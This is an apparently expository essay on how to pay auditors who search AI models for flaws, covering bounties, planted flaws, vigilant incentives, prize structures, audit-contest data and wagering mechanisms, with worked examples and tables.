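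For an auditor to break even, the bounty must be at least the cost of a search divided by the probability that the search succeeds. Suppose searching one area of a model's behaviour costs $50 and reveals a flaw half the time if there is one. If 1% of areas contain a flaw, one search in 200 succeeds, and the break-even bounty is $10,000. If the developer fixes most of the flaws and only 0.1% of areas still have one, the break-even bounty rises to $100,000.

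The principal expects to pay $50 per search in both cases, because the larger bounty is ten times as high and is paid one-tenth as often. But a $100,000 bounty may exceed the principal's budget, and few auditors can afford hundreds of unsuccessful searches while they wait for one payment. The principal also gains more by rejecting a valid finding when the bounty is larger, so auditors have more reason to doubt that they will be paid.

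*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies a related problem that is worse for the principal. A worker checks an AI system's outputs, such as image labels, and the principal pays according to whether the final answers are right. The AI makes a mistake with probability p. Suppose the worker can catch a fraction e of the mistakes at a cost of $50 × e² per task, so that catching half of them costs $12.50. At that point, extra effort costs the worker $50 per unit of e and raises the chance of a correct answer by p per unit. If the principal pays R for each correct answer, the worker will catch half of the mistakes only if R × p is at least $50.

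R has to be $500 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $5,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The principal pays R for nearly every task, since most answers are right whether or not the worker checks them. The expected payment per task therefore rises from $475 to $4,975, to induce $12.50 worth of checking. Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse, and they prove that under such a rule the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

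The proof assumes that:

- pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and can't go below zero;
- workers care only about their expected pay minus the cost of effort;
- they know how often the AI is wrong;
- each further improvement in accuracy takes at least as much effort as the last.

For more complicated payment rules based on accuracy, Yin and colleagues prove only that the payment must grow with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. This proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, so it leaves open whether a principal could do better with a rule designed for one known rate.

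A bounty avoids the worst of this problem because the principal pays only when somebody catches a mistake. In the same example, a $500 bounty at a 10% error rate induces the same effort as a $5,000 bounty at a 1% error rate, and the expected payment per task is $25 in both cases. The bounty must therefore grow as 1/p as the error rate p falls, but the principal's expected spending does not. The theorem matters for audits mainly when a principal pays auditors for correct verdicts, including the verdict that nothing is wrong.

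Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that is also useful for bounties. The principal deliberately shows the worker a wrong AI answer on some tasks, chosen at random, and pays a bonus if the worker corrects it. If this happens on 10% of tasks, a $500 bonus leads the worker in the example to catch half of the mistakes, however accurate the AI normally is. The expected bonus is again $25 per task.

In simulations based on opinion survey data, the method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to produce an equally precise estimate. It still did better when the workers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the principal expected. But all the workers were simulated, so these results are not evidence of how people would behave.

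### Planted flaws

In an audit, the principal can plant known flaws in the model and pay auditors for finding them. Suppose the model has 1,000 areas, 10 of which contain a real flaw, and an auditor examines each area once at a cost of $50. If the principal plants flaws in another 90 areas, 10% of areas contain a flaw and the break-even bounty falls from $10,000 to $1,000.

| | Real flaws only | With 90 planted flaws |
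|---|---|---|
| Areas with a flaw | 10 | 100 |
| Bounty | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Real flaws found, on average | 5 | 5 |
| Planted flaws found, on average | 0 | 45 |
| Total outlay | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of outlay spent on planted flaws | 0% | 90% |

Planting flaws saves the principal nothing on average. It still spends $50 per search and $10,000 for each real flaw it learns about, and nine-tenths of the money now pays for flaws it planted. In return, the principal can afford the bounty it promises, and auditors get paid regularly. An auditor who makes 100 searches has a 39% chance of earning anything when all the flaws are real, compared with 99% when planted flaws are added. A smaller bounty also makes a worthless report less profitable.

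The principal can also use the planted flaws to estimate how hard people looked. If auditors find 45 of the 90 planted flaws, they are catching about half of the flaws, so five real findings suggest that about five more real flaws remain. If they find 45 planted flaws and no real ones, the principal has some evidence that the model is sound. An ordinary competition with no findings would not provide that evidence. These estimates are reliable only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones.

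*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) adds planted bugs to the entry model for software bounties. In this model, a real bug may or may not exist. The principal chooses how easy the planted bug is to find, and the bounties it promises can't exceed its budget in total. An auditor compares the cost of searching with the expected winnings from both kinds of bug.

They work through a case with two auditors whose costs, as before, are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000 (converted here from abstract units at $10,000 per unit). There is a 50% chance that a bug exists, and finding it is worth $20,000 to the principal. If it exists, each auditor who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. The budget is $5,000. If the principal offers all of it as a bounty for the real bug, auditors search only if their cost is below about $1,200, and they find the bug 12% of the time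 when it exists. The principal would do best if auditors searched whenever their cost was below about $2,200, but achieving that with the real bug alone would require a bounty of about $9,400.

With a planted bug that every searcher finds, the principal can reach the same threshold within the $5,000 budget by promising about $3,400 for the real bug and $1,600 for the planted one. Auditors then find the real bug 21% of the time when it exists, and the principal's expected gain after paying them rises from $882 to $1,111. The expected outlay is about $990, including roughly $630 for the planted bug. It would be the same if the principal could promise $9,400 for the real bug alone, because expected outlay in this model depends only on the threshold and how many auditors search. A planted bug therefore helps only when the budget is too small to reach the threshold with a bounty on the real bug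 alone.

Gersbach and colleagues also prove that one planted bug is enough. Planted bugs serve only to attract searchers, so the principal should put all the money for them into the one that is easiest to find. This result depends on treating a search as all or nothing. In their model, anyone who searches has an independent chance of finding each bug, so an auditor who finds the easy planted bug has also looked properly for the real one. In practice, an auditor could find the easy bug, collect the money and stop searching. A principal that wants auditors to search all of an AI model would probably need many planted flaws of varying difficulty, spread across the areas it cares about.

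If the principal pays less for planted flaws than for real ones, it has an incentive to claim that a real finding was planted. It could also announce planted flaws that don't exist in order to attract auditors. Gersbach and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent both. A notary could certify the planted bug before the competition starts, or the principal could publish a cryptographic commitment to the altered code, as it can for hidden test cases. A zero-knowledge proof would let auditors check from the start that a planted bug exists without learning where it is, but it requires sophisticated tools even for ordinary software.

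Organisers can plant a bug in software by changing a few lines of code, but to plant a flaw in a language model they would probably have to train it into a copy of the model. That training might change the model's behaviour in other ways, and the auditors would then be examining a somewhat different model from the one people use.

### When auditors recognise planted flaws

Planted flaws motivate auditors to search for real ones only if auditors can't tell which areas the principal has tampered with. If they could recognise all 90 planted flaws in the example, they would collect $1,000 for each and ignore the rest of the model, because searching an untouched area would cost them $50 and earn them about $5 on average. The principal would spend up to $90,000 and learn about no real flaws, which is much worse than planting nothing.

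Partial recognition also discourages searching. If auditors recognise half of the planted flaws, 955 areas remain where they don't know whether to expect a flaw, and 55 of these contain one. A search there earns about $29 on average, so auditors stop looking there too. The bounty would have to rise to about $1,740 to bring them back. Setting the bounty exactly at the break-even point therefore leaves no margin for error.

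Yin and colleagues describe a gentler decline, because their workers can choose how much effort to make. Workers make less effort the less likely they think it is that a task is a planted one, and they stop only when they can rule out a planted error before checking. In a simulation in which workers underestimated the likelihood of a planted task by 20%, the method did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives.

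They argue that the hardest errors to recognise are genuine ones that the AI made in the past and somebody corrected. Invented errors are easier to produce in quantity, but they have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes. By analogy, an AI developer could restore flaws it had found and fixed in earlier versions of a model. These flaws would have to be ones that were never made public, or auditors could test for every known flaw and collect the bounty without searching for anything new.

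### Paying for vigilance

A bounty rewards auditors for finding flaws, so an auditor who checks carefully and finds nothing earns nothing. Bova et al. (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that this can destroy a market for auditors. In their model, a government pays auditors to inspect AI companies but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Only good auditors spend money on tools and staff, and only they can detect unsafe behaviour. Companies can see whether their auditor is good, and some behave safely only if it is.

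Bova et al. use the term adversarial incentives for government payments that mainly reward auditors for catching unsafe behaviour. Under these payments, companies with good auditors behave safely, so the good auditors have nothing to catch and can't recover their costs. The auditors then stop investing, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely. Bova et al. recommend vigilant incentives, which pay auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Paying every auditor the same amount unconditionally would not work, because it would still be cheaper to be a bad one.

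A vigilant rule for the $50 search would pay the auditor a fee for each area and withhold it if a missed flaw came to light. If 1% of areas contain a flaw, searching reduces the chance of missing one from 1% to 0.5%. Because this lowers the risk of losing the fee by only half a percentage point, the fee has to be $10,000 to make a $50 search worthwhile, and the principal pays it for almost every area. The next table compares this rule with a bounty and assumes, in the rule's favor, that every missed flaw eventually comes to light.

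| Payment rule | Areas with a flaw | Bounty or fee | Expected outlay per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, real flaws only | 1% | $10,000 | $50 |
| Bounty, with planted flaws | 10% | $1,000 | $50 |
| Fee withheld after a miss, real flaws only | 1% | $10,000 | $9,950 |
| Fee withheld after a miss, with planted flaws | 10% | $1,000 | $950 |

This is the incentive collapse that Yin and colleagues describe, because the fee depends only on whether the auditor's verdict was right. Planted flaws cut the outlay by about 90%, far more than they do with a bounty, but the rule remains expensive. It would cost much less if the principal could fine auditors as well as withhold the fee. With planted flaws, a fee of $100 and a fine of $900 for each miss would make searching worthwhile at a net outlay of $50, but auditors would have to risk their own money.

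Vigilant incentives work better in the model of Bova et al. because companies cut corners when their auditor is weak. A weak auditor therefore has more violations to miss and is much more likely to be exposed than a good one. In an audit competition, however, most flaws are in the AI model before the audit starts, and their number does not depend on how diligent the auditor is.

Bova et al. also say that the government would itself need a strong capacity to monitor the market, since somebody has to discover what the auditors missed. In their model, paying auditors helped less with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Where the risks are low, paying for strict audits may also slow companies down for little benefit.

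Another difficulty is that nobody in an open competition has agreed to examine any particular area, so nobody is to blame for missing a flaw in it. Penalties for misses make more sense for auditors the principal has hired to cover assigned areas. The principal could hire a few such auditors and offer everyone else a bounty for flaws in the same areas, so that outsiders' findings would show what the hired auditors had missed. The fee an auditor forfeits for a miss would have to be larger than the bounty, or the auditor could profit by keeping quiet about a flaw and letting a friend report it.

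## How many auditors should win

The number of prizes affects which flaws auditors look for. Some principals want to know the worst thing their model can do, while others want a long list of flaws to fix. A developer deciding whether to release a model may postpone the release because of one catastrophic flaw, and learns little more from a twentieth moderate one. A developer that is going to release the model anyway wants to know about the moderate flaws too.

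Suppose a model has a severe flaw in one area and a moderate flaw in another, and everybody knows which area is which. Ten auditors each have time to search one area, and a search finds the flaw there half the time. The principal gives a $12,000 pot to whoever reports the most severe flaw, choosing at random if several do. All ten auditors then search the area with the severe flaw. An auditor who switched to the other area would win only if the other nine all failed, and would expect about $12 instead of $1,199. The principal almost certainly learns about the severe flaw and never learns about the moderate one.

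If the principal instead offers $8,000 for the severe flaw and $4,000 for the moderate one, seven auditors search the first area, three search the second, and nobody gains by switching. The chance of finding the severe flaw falls only slightly, from 99.9% to 99.2%, while the chance of finding the moderate one rises from zero to 87.5%.

Paying for each distinct finding spreads auditors out in this example because those searching the same area often find the same flaw. If a search succeeded only 5% of the time, they would rarely duplicate one another's findings, and all ten would stay in the first area under either rule. The principal would have to offer more than $6,400 for the moderate flaw before anyone looked for it.

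### What the number of prizes does to risk

The number of prizes also affects who enters. If ten equally able auditors compete for one prize of $12,000, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning and earns $1,200 on average. With three prizes of $4,000, each auditor has a three-in-ten chance of winning one and still earns $1,200 on average. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely earnings vary around the average, falls from $3,600 to about $1,833.

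A cautious auditor might value a contest at its expected pay minus $1 for every $10 of standard deviation. The single-prize contest is then worth $840 to this auditor, and the three-prize contest about $1,017. If taking part takes $900 worth of work, the auditor enters only the three-prize contest.

A strong auditor may have the opposite preference. An auditor with a 50% chance of first place expects $6,000 from the single prize, but can't expect more than $4,000 from three equal prizes, even if certain to finish in the top three. The other nine auditors would expect $667 each under one prize and at least $889 under three, so equal prizes shift expected winnings from the strongest auditor to the others. If the strong auditor could earn $5,000 elsewhere, they would enter only the single-prize contest.

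The next table adds two more ways to spend $12,000. In the last row, the model has twelve flaws and auditors report all of them. For each flaw, the principal pays one auditor $1,000. When all ten auditors are equally able, each has a one-in-ten chance of collecting any given payment, independent of the other payments. When one auditor is stronger, that auditor's chance is 50%.

| Payment rule | Standard deviation with ten equal auditors | Strong auditor's expected pay |
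|---|---|---|
| One prize of $12,000 | $3,600 | $6,000 |
| Prizes of $7,000, $3,000 and $2,000 | $2,182 | At most $5,000 |
| Three prizes of $4,000 | $1,833 | At most $4,000 |
| $1,000 for each of twelve findings | $1,039 | $6,000 |

Payment per finding suits both kinds of auditor here. It gives the cautious one the steadiest income and the strong one as much as a single prize would. This advantage depends on the model having many flaws. If it had only one, payment per finding would amount to a single prize of $1,000, and few people would enter.

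Auditors' dislike of risk is one of the better reasons to offer several prizes. *Effective Prize Structure for Simple Crowdsourcing Contests with Participation Costs* (Sarne and Lepioshkin, 2017) cites a result by Archak and Sundararajan for contests in which people choose how hard to work. If contestants care only about expected earnings, the organiser should put all the prize money into first prize, even if it wants several good entries. If they dislike risk enough, the organiser may do best to offer more prizes than the number of entries it wants.

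### Why one prize often produces the best entry

*Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2018) shows that offering several prizes doesn't always improve the best entry, even though more people may enter and the best of many entries might be better than the best of a few. In its model, equally able people decide whether to enter a contest and how good an entry to produce. Better entries take more effort, and even the worst one takes some, such as the time spent reading the task. The organiser can rank the entries without error.

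People keep entering until the expected profit is zero. If the organiser moves money from first prize to a lower one without changing the expected total payout, the expected quality of the best entry can't rise. More people may enter, but each has less reason to produce a winning entry. The proof assumes that the percentage increase in cost from each further unit of quality does not grow as quality rises.

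A small example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Two people can each enter at a cost of $2,000 plus $1,000 per point of quality, and a sole entrant counts as the winner. The organiser expects to pay $9,600 in every row.

| Winner's net payment | Loser's net payment | Chance that each person enters | Expected quality of the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,976 | $1,000 | 87% | 4.3 |
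| $10,000 | $0 | 80% | 4.7 |
| $10,853 | −$1,000 | 75% | 5.0 |

Paying the loser attracts entrants but makes the best entry worse. In the last row, everybody pays $1,000 to enter, and the winner gets the fees along with the prize. This discourages people from entering but improves the best entry. Ghosh and McAfee prove that a small entry fee can improve on a free contest with one prize. They also find that subsidising entry may raise average quality, although it doesn't in this example.

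Ghosh and McAfee defend the assumption of equal ability for tasks such as writing product reviews, where effort matters more than expertise. Finding flaws in a language model depends more on expertise. Their model also leaves out luck, so an entrant who makes the effort needed for a certain quality always achieves it, whereas an auditor who makes the same effort may not find a flaw.

Sarne and Lepioshkin study the other extreme, in which people choose only whether to enter, and the quality of each entry is random. The organiser wants to maximise the value of the best entry minus what it pays out. If everyone has the same cost and the same distribution of quality, one prize is again best.

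The proof compares contests with equal participation to show that splitting the pot gains the organiser nothing if the organiser can choose its size. When there are more prizes than entrants, some prizes go unpaid, which saves the organiser money but makes entry less attractive. A smaller single prize would attract the same participation, and therefore produce the same expected best entry. Entrants in both contests earn just enough on average to cover their costs, so the expected payout is also the same.

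### When several prizes do better

If auditors differ, a single prize can overpay the strong ones. Sarne and Lepioshkin give an example with two contestants (amounts are converted here at $10,000 per unit). The stronger one's entry is worth $0 to $33,000 to the principal, and entering costs that contestant $1,650. The weaker one's entry is worth $0 to $23,000, and entering costs $2,200. Every value in each range is equally likely. If both enter, the weaker contestant wins only 35% of the time, so the principal must offer about $6,310 to attract both with one prize. The principal would do better to pay $1,650 and attract only the stronger one.

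A first prize of about $1,020 and a second prize of about $2,830 attract both auditors, and each auditor expects to earn exactly the cost of entering.

| Prizes | Who enters | Expected value of the best entry | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,310 | Both | $19,170 | $12,860 |
| $1,650 | Stronger only | $16,500 | $14,850 |
| $1,020 and $2,830 | Both | $19,170 | $15,320 |

The second prize is larger because the weaker contestant is more likely to win it. This design works only because contestants in the model can't change their own quality. In an audit, an auditor with a severe finding could submit a mediocre one instead and collect the larger prize.

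The scheme has a second flaw. Under Sarne and Lepioshkin's own conditions, there is an equilibrium in which neither contestant enters, because a sole entrant would win only the first prize, which doesn't cover either contestant's costs. They describe entry by both contestants as the only equilibrium.

Gersbach and colleagues, whose model of searching for a single flaw supplied the entry threshold in the previous section, find that one prize gives the highest chance of discovery but may not leave the principal best off. Both results can hold when the total payout is allowed to vary. Take the earlier example of two auditors whose search costs range from $0 to $10,000 and who each have a 50% chance of success. Suppose the flaw is worth $20,000 to the principal, who has set aside the same amount. With a single $20,000 prize, the chance of discovery is 64%. The expected payout is $12,800, which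 equals the expected value of discovery, so the principal gains nothing on average. If the principal instead offers two prizes of $10,000 and pays the second only when both auditors find the flaw, the chance of discovery falls to 44%, but the expected payout falls to $5,000 and the principal gains $3,750 on average.

A single prize of about $11,430 would achieve exactly the same result as splitting the pot. Splitting helps only because the pot was too large. Gersbach and colleagues prove that a principal who can freely choose the size of the prize loses nothing by offering just one.

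The best number of winners also depends on what auditors know when they decide to enter. In a model by Ghosh and Kleinberg, which both later papers build on, people already know how good their entry is, and the best rule gives equal prizes to a fixed number of top entries. Someone who knows their entry is mediocre can't expect to come first, so only the lower prizes attract them. By analogy, equal prizes might suit people who noticed a flaw before the competition opened and need a reason to report it. Auditors who still have to search are closer to Sarne and Lepioshkin's contestants.

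| Model | What people decide | How people differ | Best prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and McAfee | Whether to enter and how good an entry to make | They don't | One, for the best top entry |
| Sarne and Lepioshkin, equal contestants | Whether to enter, before knowing their quality | They don't | One, for the principal's gain |
| Sarne and Lepioshkin, unequal contestants | Whether to enter, before knowing their quality | Known costs and abilities | Sometimes several |
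| Gersbach and colleagues | Whether to search | Private costs | One, for the chance of discovery |

In all of these models, the principal gains nothing from learning of a second, different flaw. The models therefore support a single prize when the principal wants to find the one worst flaw, but they are little help when the principal wants broad coverage.

### Choosing the competitors first

A principal could also keep the single prize and limit who competes for it. Xu and Larson (2014), in *Improving the Efficiency of Crowdsourcing Contests*, propose a preliminary round that admits only the strongest contestants, so that people with little chance of winning don't waste their effort. Contestants state their expertise and how much effort they can make, and the principal multiplies the two to predict the quality of their work. The principal then admits the top K and charges each an entry fee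 equal to the profit the best excluded contestant would have expected in that person's place.

Suppose the prize is $15,000 and the organiser admits two of three contestants, whose planned work costs $3,000, $2,500 and $2,000. In this model, the cost of the work also measures its predicted quality. The difference in quality between two entries also includes a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of $3,000. The strongest contestant pays a fee of about $4,500 and keeps an expected profit of about $1,000. The second pays about $3,500 and keeps about $500. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because the fee doesn't depend on a contestant's own claim, and a weaker contestant who lied to get in would pay more than the place was worth.

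Xu and Larson prove this under three conditions:

- the weakest person admitted is predicted to do work at least half as good as the strongest;
- random errors are symmetric and small ones are more likely than large ones;
- the prize is above a minimum, which is about $12,400 in the example.

The first condition is a serious restriction for audits, where a few people may be far better than the rest. Fees of this size would also drive away cautious auditors and anyone without savings. Xu and Larson set out to reduce wasted work, but an auditor who examines an area and finds nothing may still have helped the principal. A principal could get an effect similar to the filter's more cheaply by inviting auditors based on past results, though newcomers would then need another way to prove themselves.

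### Paying some of the pot early

Competitions with a live leaderboard can also split the prize money over time. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) studied 57 competitions on Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate prediction model. A final prize gives contestants little reason to submit early, since rivals have weeks to overtake them. Near the end, the leading score may be so high that others give up. A prize for the leader at an intermediate date encourages early work, but it leaves less money for the final prize and makes the leading score rise sooner.

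Using a statistical model of how the contestants behaved, Lemus and Marshall estimated that a well-chosen early prize or milestone prize could achieve the same average performance with 52% of the money. They then ran a trial in which students competed in groups of up to five, and randomly assigned each group one of three prize rules. Under one rule, the first student to pass a set score received 30% of the pot and the final leader received the rest. This rule produced better results than a single final prize, by a larger margin than the model had predicted. However, they also cite a laboratory experiment by Klein and Schmutzler in which a single final prize increased effort by 41%.

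On Kaggle, everybody can see the best score so far. If the principal keeps findings secret until the end, auditors have no leading score to discourage them, so the Kaggle estimates don't apply directly. A milestone prize for the first auditor to defeat a particular safeguard would be the closest equivalent.

### Prizes and benchmark hacking

The number of prizes may also affect what kind of work contestants do. A machine-learning contest is supposed to produce a model that works on new problems, but contestants can climb the leaderboard by trying thousands of settings until one happens to score well, which is called benchmark hacking. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models this as a choice between two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as devising a new method, raises scores more for people with greater ability. Mechanistic effort, such as trying every setting, raises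 everyone's score equally, and better AI tools make it more productive. The organiser wants creative effort but can observe only the score.

In the model, competition leads the least able contestants to do more mechanistic work, but no more creative work, than they would without a contest. Larger rewards for high ranks make everybody aim for a higher score. Each additional hour of mechanistic work raises the score by less than the last, so some contestants who had relied on it entirely now find creative work worthwhile. More skewed prizes therefore reduce the share of contestants who respond to competition only with mechanistic work.

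The theorem doesn't show whether one prize works better than three equal ones from the same pot. Qiu and colleagues call a set of prizes more skewed than another if the gap between each rank and the next is at least as large. A single $12,000 prize has a larger gap between first and second place than three prizes of $4,000, but a smaller gap between third and fourth, so neither set is more skewed than the other. If last place earns nothing, making prizes more skewed always requires a larger pot. The theorem does support moving money from payments that everybody receives into wider gaps between ranks.

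Qiu and colleagues tested other parts of the model on 28 Kaggle contests held between 2010 and 2021. They used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in more than 1,300 pieces of code. Expert programmers used 1.87 creative techniques on average, compared with 0.85 for others. After adjusting for differences between contests, the gap was 0.41, and there was no clear difference in mechanistic techniques. The counts are rough, since a stronger language model confirmed only 63% of the "creative" labels when it rechecked them. The tests didn't examine whether prize structure changes anyone's behaviour, so the result about skewed prizes remains theoretical.

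In an AI audit, mechanistic effort would naturally mean running a list of known jailbreaks, and creative effort would mean looking for a new kind of failure. The surge of jailbreaks that followed the $50 payments at DEF CON fits the description of mechanistic effort. But running a known attack may reveal a real flaw, whereas tuning a model to one leaderboard may produce nothing of value. The principal wants every known attack tried, but not by ten different people. It could run those tests itself before the competition and pay outsiders only for flaws the tests missed.

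AI tools may also weaken the effect of prizes. The theorem assumes that the most able contestants still gain more from their first hour of creative work than from their first hour of mechanistic work. Once AI makes mechanistic work productive enough, everyone in the model does only mechanistic work, and scores no longer distinguish able contestants from the rest. The Kaggle data predate ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how close contests are to that point.

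### How few auditors would have been enough

Contests for auditing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, provide some evidence on coverage. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* examines about three years of reports from Code4rena, a platform that divides a prize pool according to the severity and uniqueness of each finding. For each contest, it identifies the smallest group of participants who together found every bug with a named finder. If that group were ten of 100 participants, the principal could in theory have hired those ten instead of running the contest.

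The number of credited auditors grew by about 1.2 a month and almost doubled over the period, while the size of the smallest sufficient group stayed about the same. Consensys Diligence considers this a strong indication that projects could spend their money more efficiently. It shows the size of the smallest sufficient group only in a graph, and its figure of ten out of 100 is hypothetical.

The smallest sufficient group can never be larger than the number of bugs found, because one finder per bug is always enough. This makes the result less striking. Suppose 100 equally able auditors each have a 5% chance of finding each of ten bugs. Together they will probably find them all, and afterwards we could always pick out ten or fewer auditors who found every bug the full group did. But ten auditors chosen in advance would find only about four of the bugs on average. The group size may have been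 stable only because the number of bugs per contest was stable.

Choosing auditors by skill is more realistic, and Consensys Diligence tried this too. It ranked participants by their results and added them to each contest one at a time, starting with the best. It gave a high-severity bug nine points, a medium one three and any other bug one. Each additional auditor contributed less, but the later ones still found bugs that the best had missed. Because the ranking used results from the same contests, it probably overstates how well selecting by skill would have worked in advance.

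The ten highest-ranked auditors were also hard to replace. In contests where one of them found anything, bugs that nobody else reported made up 8.9% of the total value on average. This overstates what a principal should expect from inviting one, because it excludes contests where the auditor found nothing. A principal running an open contest also can't be sure that any of them will take part. Some platforms have responded by paying a few skilled auditors a fixed wage or by holding invitation-only contests. A principal that wants broad coverage could pay a few proven auditors a fixed wage and everyone else per finding, which would keep the crowd's contribution without relying on the best auditors to turn up.

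## Wagers on the auditor's own finding

Under most of the payment rules discussed so far, an auditor who submits a worthless finding loses only the time it took. In a wager, the auditor also stakes money on a stated probability that a claim is true, and wins or loses according to how accurate that probability is. The claim must be one the principal can check, such as "this attack will succeed in at least five of ten fresh runs". Other auditors stake money on their own probabilities for the same claim, and then the principal runs the test.

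### The payoff formula

The standard rule of this kind is the weighted-score wagering mechanism. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, developed it for forecasts of events such as elections, so applying it to audit findings is an inference. Auditor i's net payoff is

wᵢ × (sᵢ − S)

The symbols have these meanings:

- wᵢ is the amount auditor i stakes, and W is the total that all auditors stake;
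- pᵢ is the probability that auditor i gives the claim;
- y is 1 if the flaw reproduces in the test and 0 if it doesn't;
- sᵢ = 1 − (y − pᵢ)² is auditor i's score, which lies between 0 and 1;
- S = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / W is the average score of all n auditors, weighted by their stakes.

Auditors who score above the average take money from those who score below it. Scores can't differ by more than 1, so nobody loses more than their stake.

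The payoffs always sum to zero. Summing wᵢsᵢ over all auditors gives W × S, by the definition of S. Summing wᵢS also gives W × S, so the second sum cancels the first.

To see why honest reports are best, note that an auditor's own score appears twice in the payoff, once as sᵢ and once inside S. Together, the two appearances multiply the score by wᵢ(1 − wᵢ/W), which is positive as long as somebody else has staked money. The rest of the payoff depends only on the stakes, the other auditors' reports and the outcome. An auditor who wants the most money on average therefore wants the highest expected score. For an auditor who believes the probability is q and reports p, that score is

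q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the same derivation. Only the last term depends on the report, and it costs the auditor nothing when p equals q.

Lambert and colleagues also prove that this is essentially the only smooth rule that treats all participants alike, rewards people for being closer to the truth and for having less accurate rivals, and is unaffected by splitting a stake among several accounts or multiplying everybody's stake by the same number.

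### Two auditors with $100 each

Suppose two auditors stake $100 each on whether a flaw will reproduce. The first reports 90% and the second 50%.

| Outcome | First auditor's score | Second auditor's score | Average | First auditor's payoff | Second auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw reproduces | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.87 | +$12 | −$12 |
| Flaw doesn't reproduce | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.47 | −$28 | +$28 |

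If the correct probability is 90%, the first auditor's expected gain is 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $28 = $8. Reporting 80% or 100% instead would lower it to $7.50.

The second auditor also expects to gain $8, based on the 50% estimate. Both are willing to bet because each thinks the other is wrong, but the payoffs sum to zero, so they can't both gain on average. If the 90% estimate is correct, the second auditor loses $8 on average.

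### Why wagers alone don't pay for an audit

Suppose the first auditor had to spend $30 on an investigation to arrive at 90%. Winning $8 on average wouldn't cover that cost. Even if the investigation settled the question, and any number of other auditors staked $100 each on 50%, the expected gain would still be below $25. With two auditors, each would have to stake $375 for the first to break even, and the second would then lose $30 on average.

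The second auditor also has a reason to leave. An auditor who is guessing and realises that the other has investigated should expect to lose. Once the second auditor withdraws, the first has nobody to bet against and earns nothing. Under the no-trade theorem, a general result of this kind in economics, rational people who started with the same beliefs won't bet with one another purely for profit. Lambert and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that people enjoy betting, as they do at a racetrack. For experts who don't, they say an outside subsidy is often necessary. Their model omits the cost of investigating.

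In an audit, wagers have the further problem that they pay for disagreement rather than discovery. Suppose an auditor finds a severe flaw and documents it so well that everyone who reads the report gives it a 99% chance of reproducing. Everyone then gets the same score, and the auditor wins nothing. A principal that wants people to search for flaws therefore has to add a bounty to the wagers.

### What auditors know about one another

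The proof that honest reporting is best treats rivals' stakes and reports as fixed, but in a small competition those stakes and reports may carry information about the flaw. Suppose an auditor stakes $100 and believes the flaw has a 50% chance of reproducing. The only rival knows the answer, and stakes $50 if the flaw reproduces and $200 if it doesn't. The rival supplies a third of the total stake in the first case and two-thirds in the second, so the accuracy of the auditor's report affects their payoff twice as much when the flaw doesn't reproduce. The auditor therefore does best by reporting 33% instead of 50%.

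Lambert and colleagues find that this distortion shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows. In their example with three people, it moves a report only from 50% to about 49%. But an audit finding that needs specialist knowledge may attract only two or three bettors.

An auditor who can guess the other reports can also make money without knowing anything about the flaw. If a third auditor stakes $100 on 70% in the earlier example, they gain $2.67 whether or not the flaw reproduces. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that such opportunities divert rewards from the people who know most. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) summarises their solution as comparing each participant with the aggregate of everybody else's reports. If the aggregate is a simple average, the third auditor's 70% equals it and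 earns nothing. The payoffs no longer always sum to zero, and the principal may keep some of the stakes.

### Language models that learn to wager

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, adapt the rule to combine several language models' answers, giving more weight to models with larger stakes. Under the original rule, a stake reveals little about how much a participant knows, because anyone who expects to beat the average should stake as much as the rules allow, and everyone else should stake nothing.

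The new payoff is wᵢ × (sᵢ − b − c × wᵢ). Here b measures how well the rivals did, calculated without participant i's report or stake, and c is a constant that makes each extra unit of stake reduce the payoff by more than the last. The best stake is the expected value of sᵢ − b divided by 2c, or zero if that is negative. In the experiments c was one half, so the best stake equaled this expected value when it was positive.

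In the two-auditor example, the first auditor expects a score of 0.91 against the second's 0.75, an advantage of 0.16. If one unit of stake is $100, the first auditor should stake $16 and can expect to gain $1.28. This rule therefore covers even less of the cost of a $30 investigation.

The experiments used four fairly small models from 2024, two of them specialised in medicine. Each model gave its probabilities for a question and passed its internal state to a small added network, which chose the stake. The model's own payout was then enough to calculate which stake would have been best. Training moved the network towards that stake and left the model unchanged. All the networks trained at the same time, without access to the rivals' reports.

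The next table compares the accuracy of four ways to answer the questions. The central method learns how to weight the models by using all their internal states, which independent participants would normally keep private.

| Test set | Equal weights | Best single model | Central method | Wagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | 76.5% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 81.2% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 85.2% | 87.2% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
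| ARC-Challenge (science questions, after training on MMLU) | 87.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.9% |
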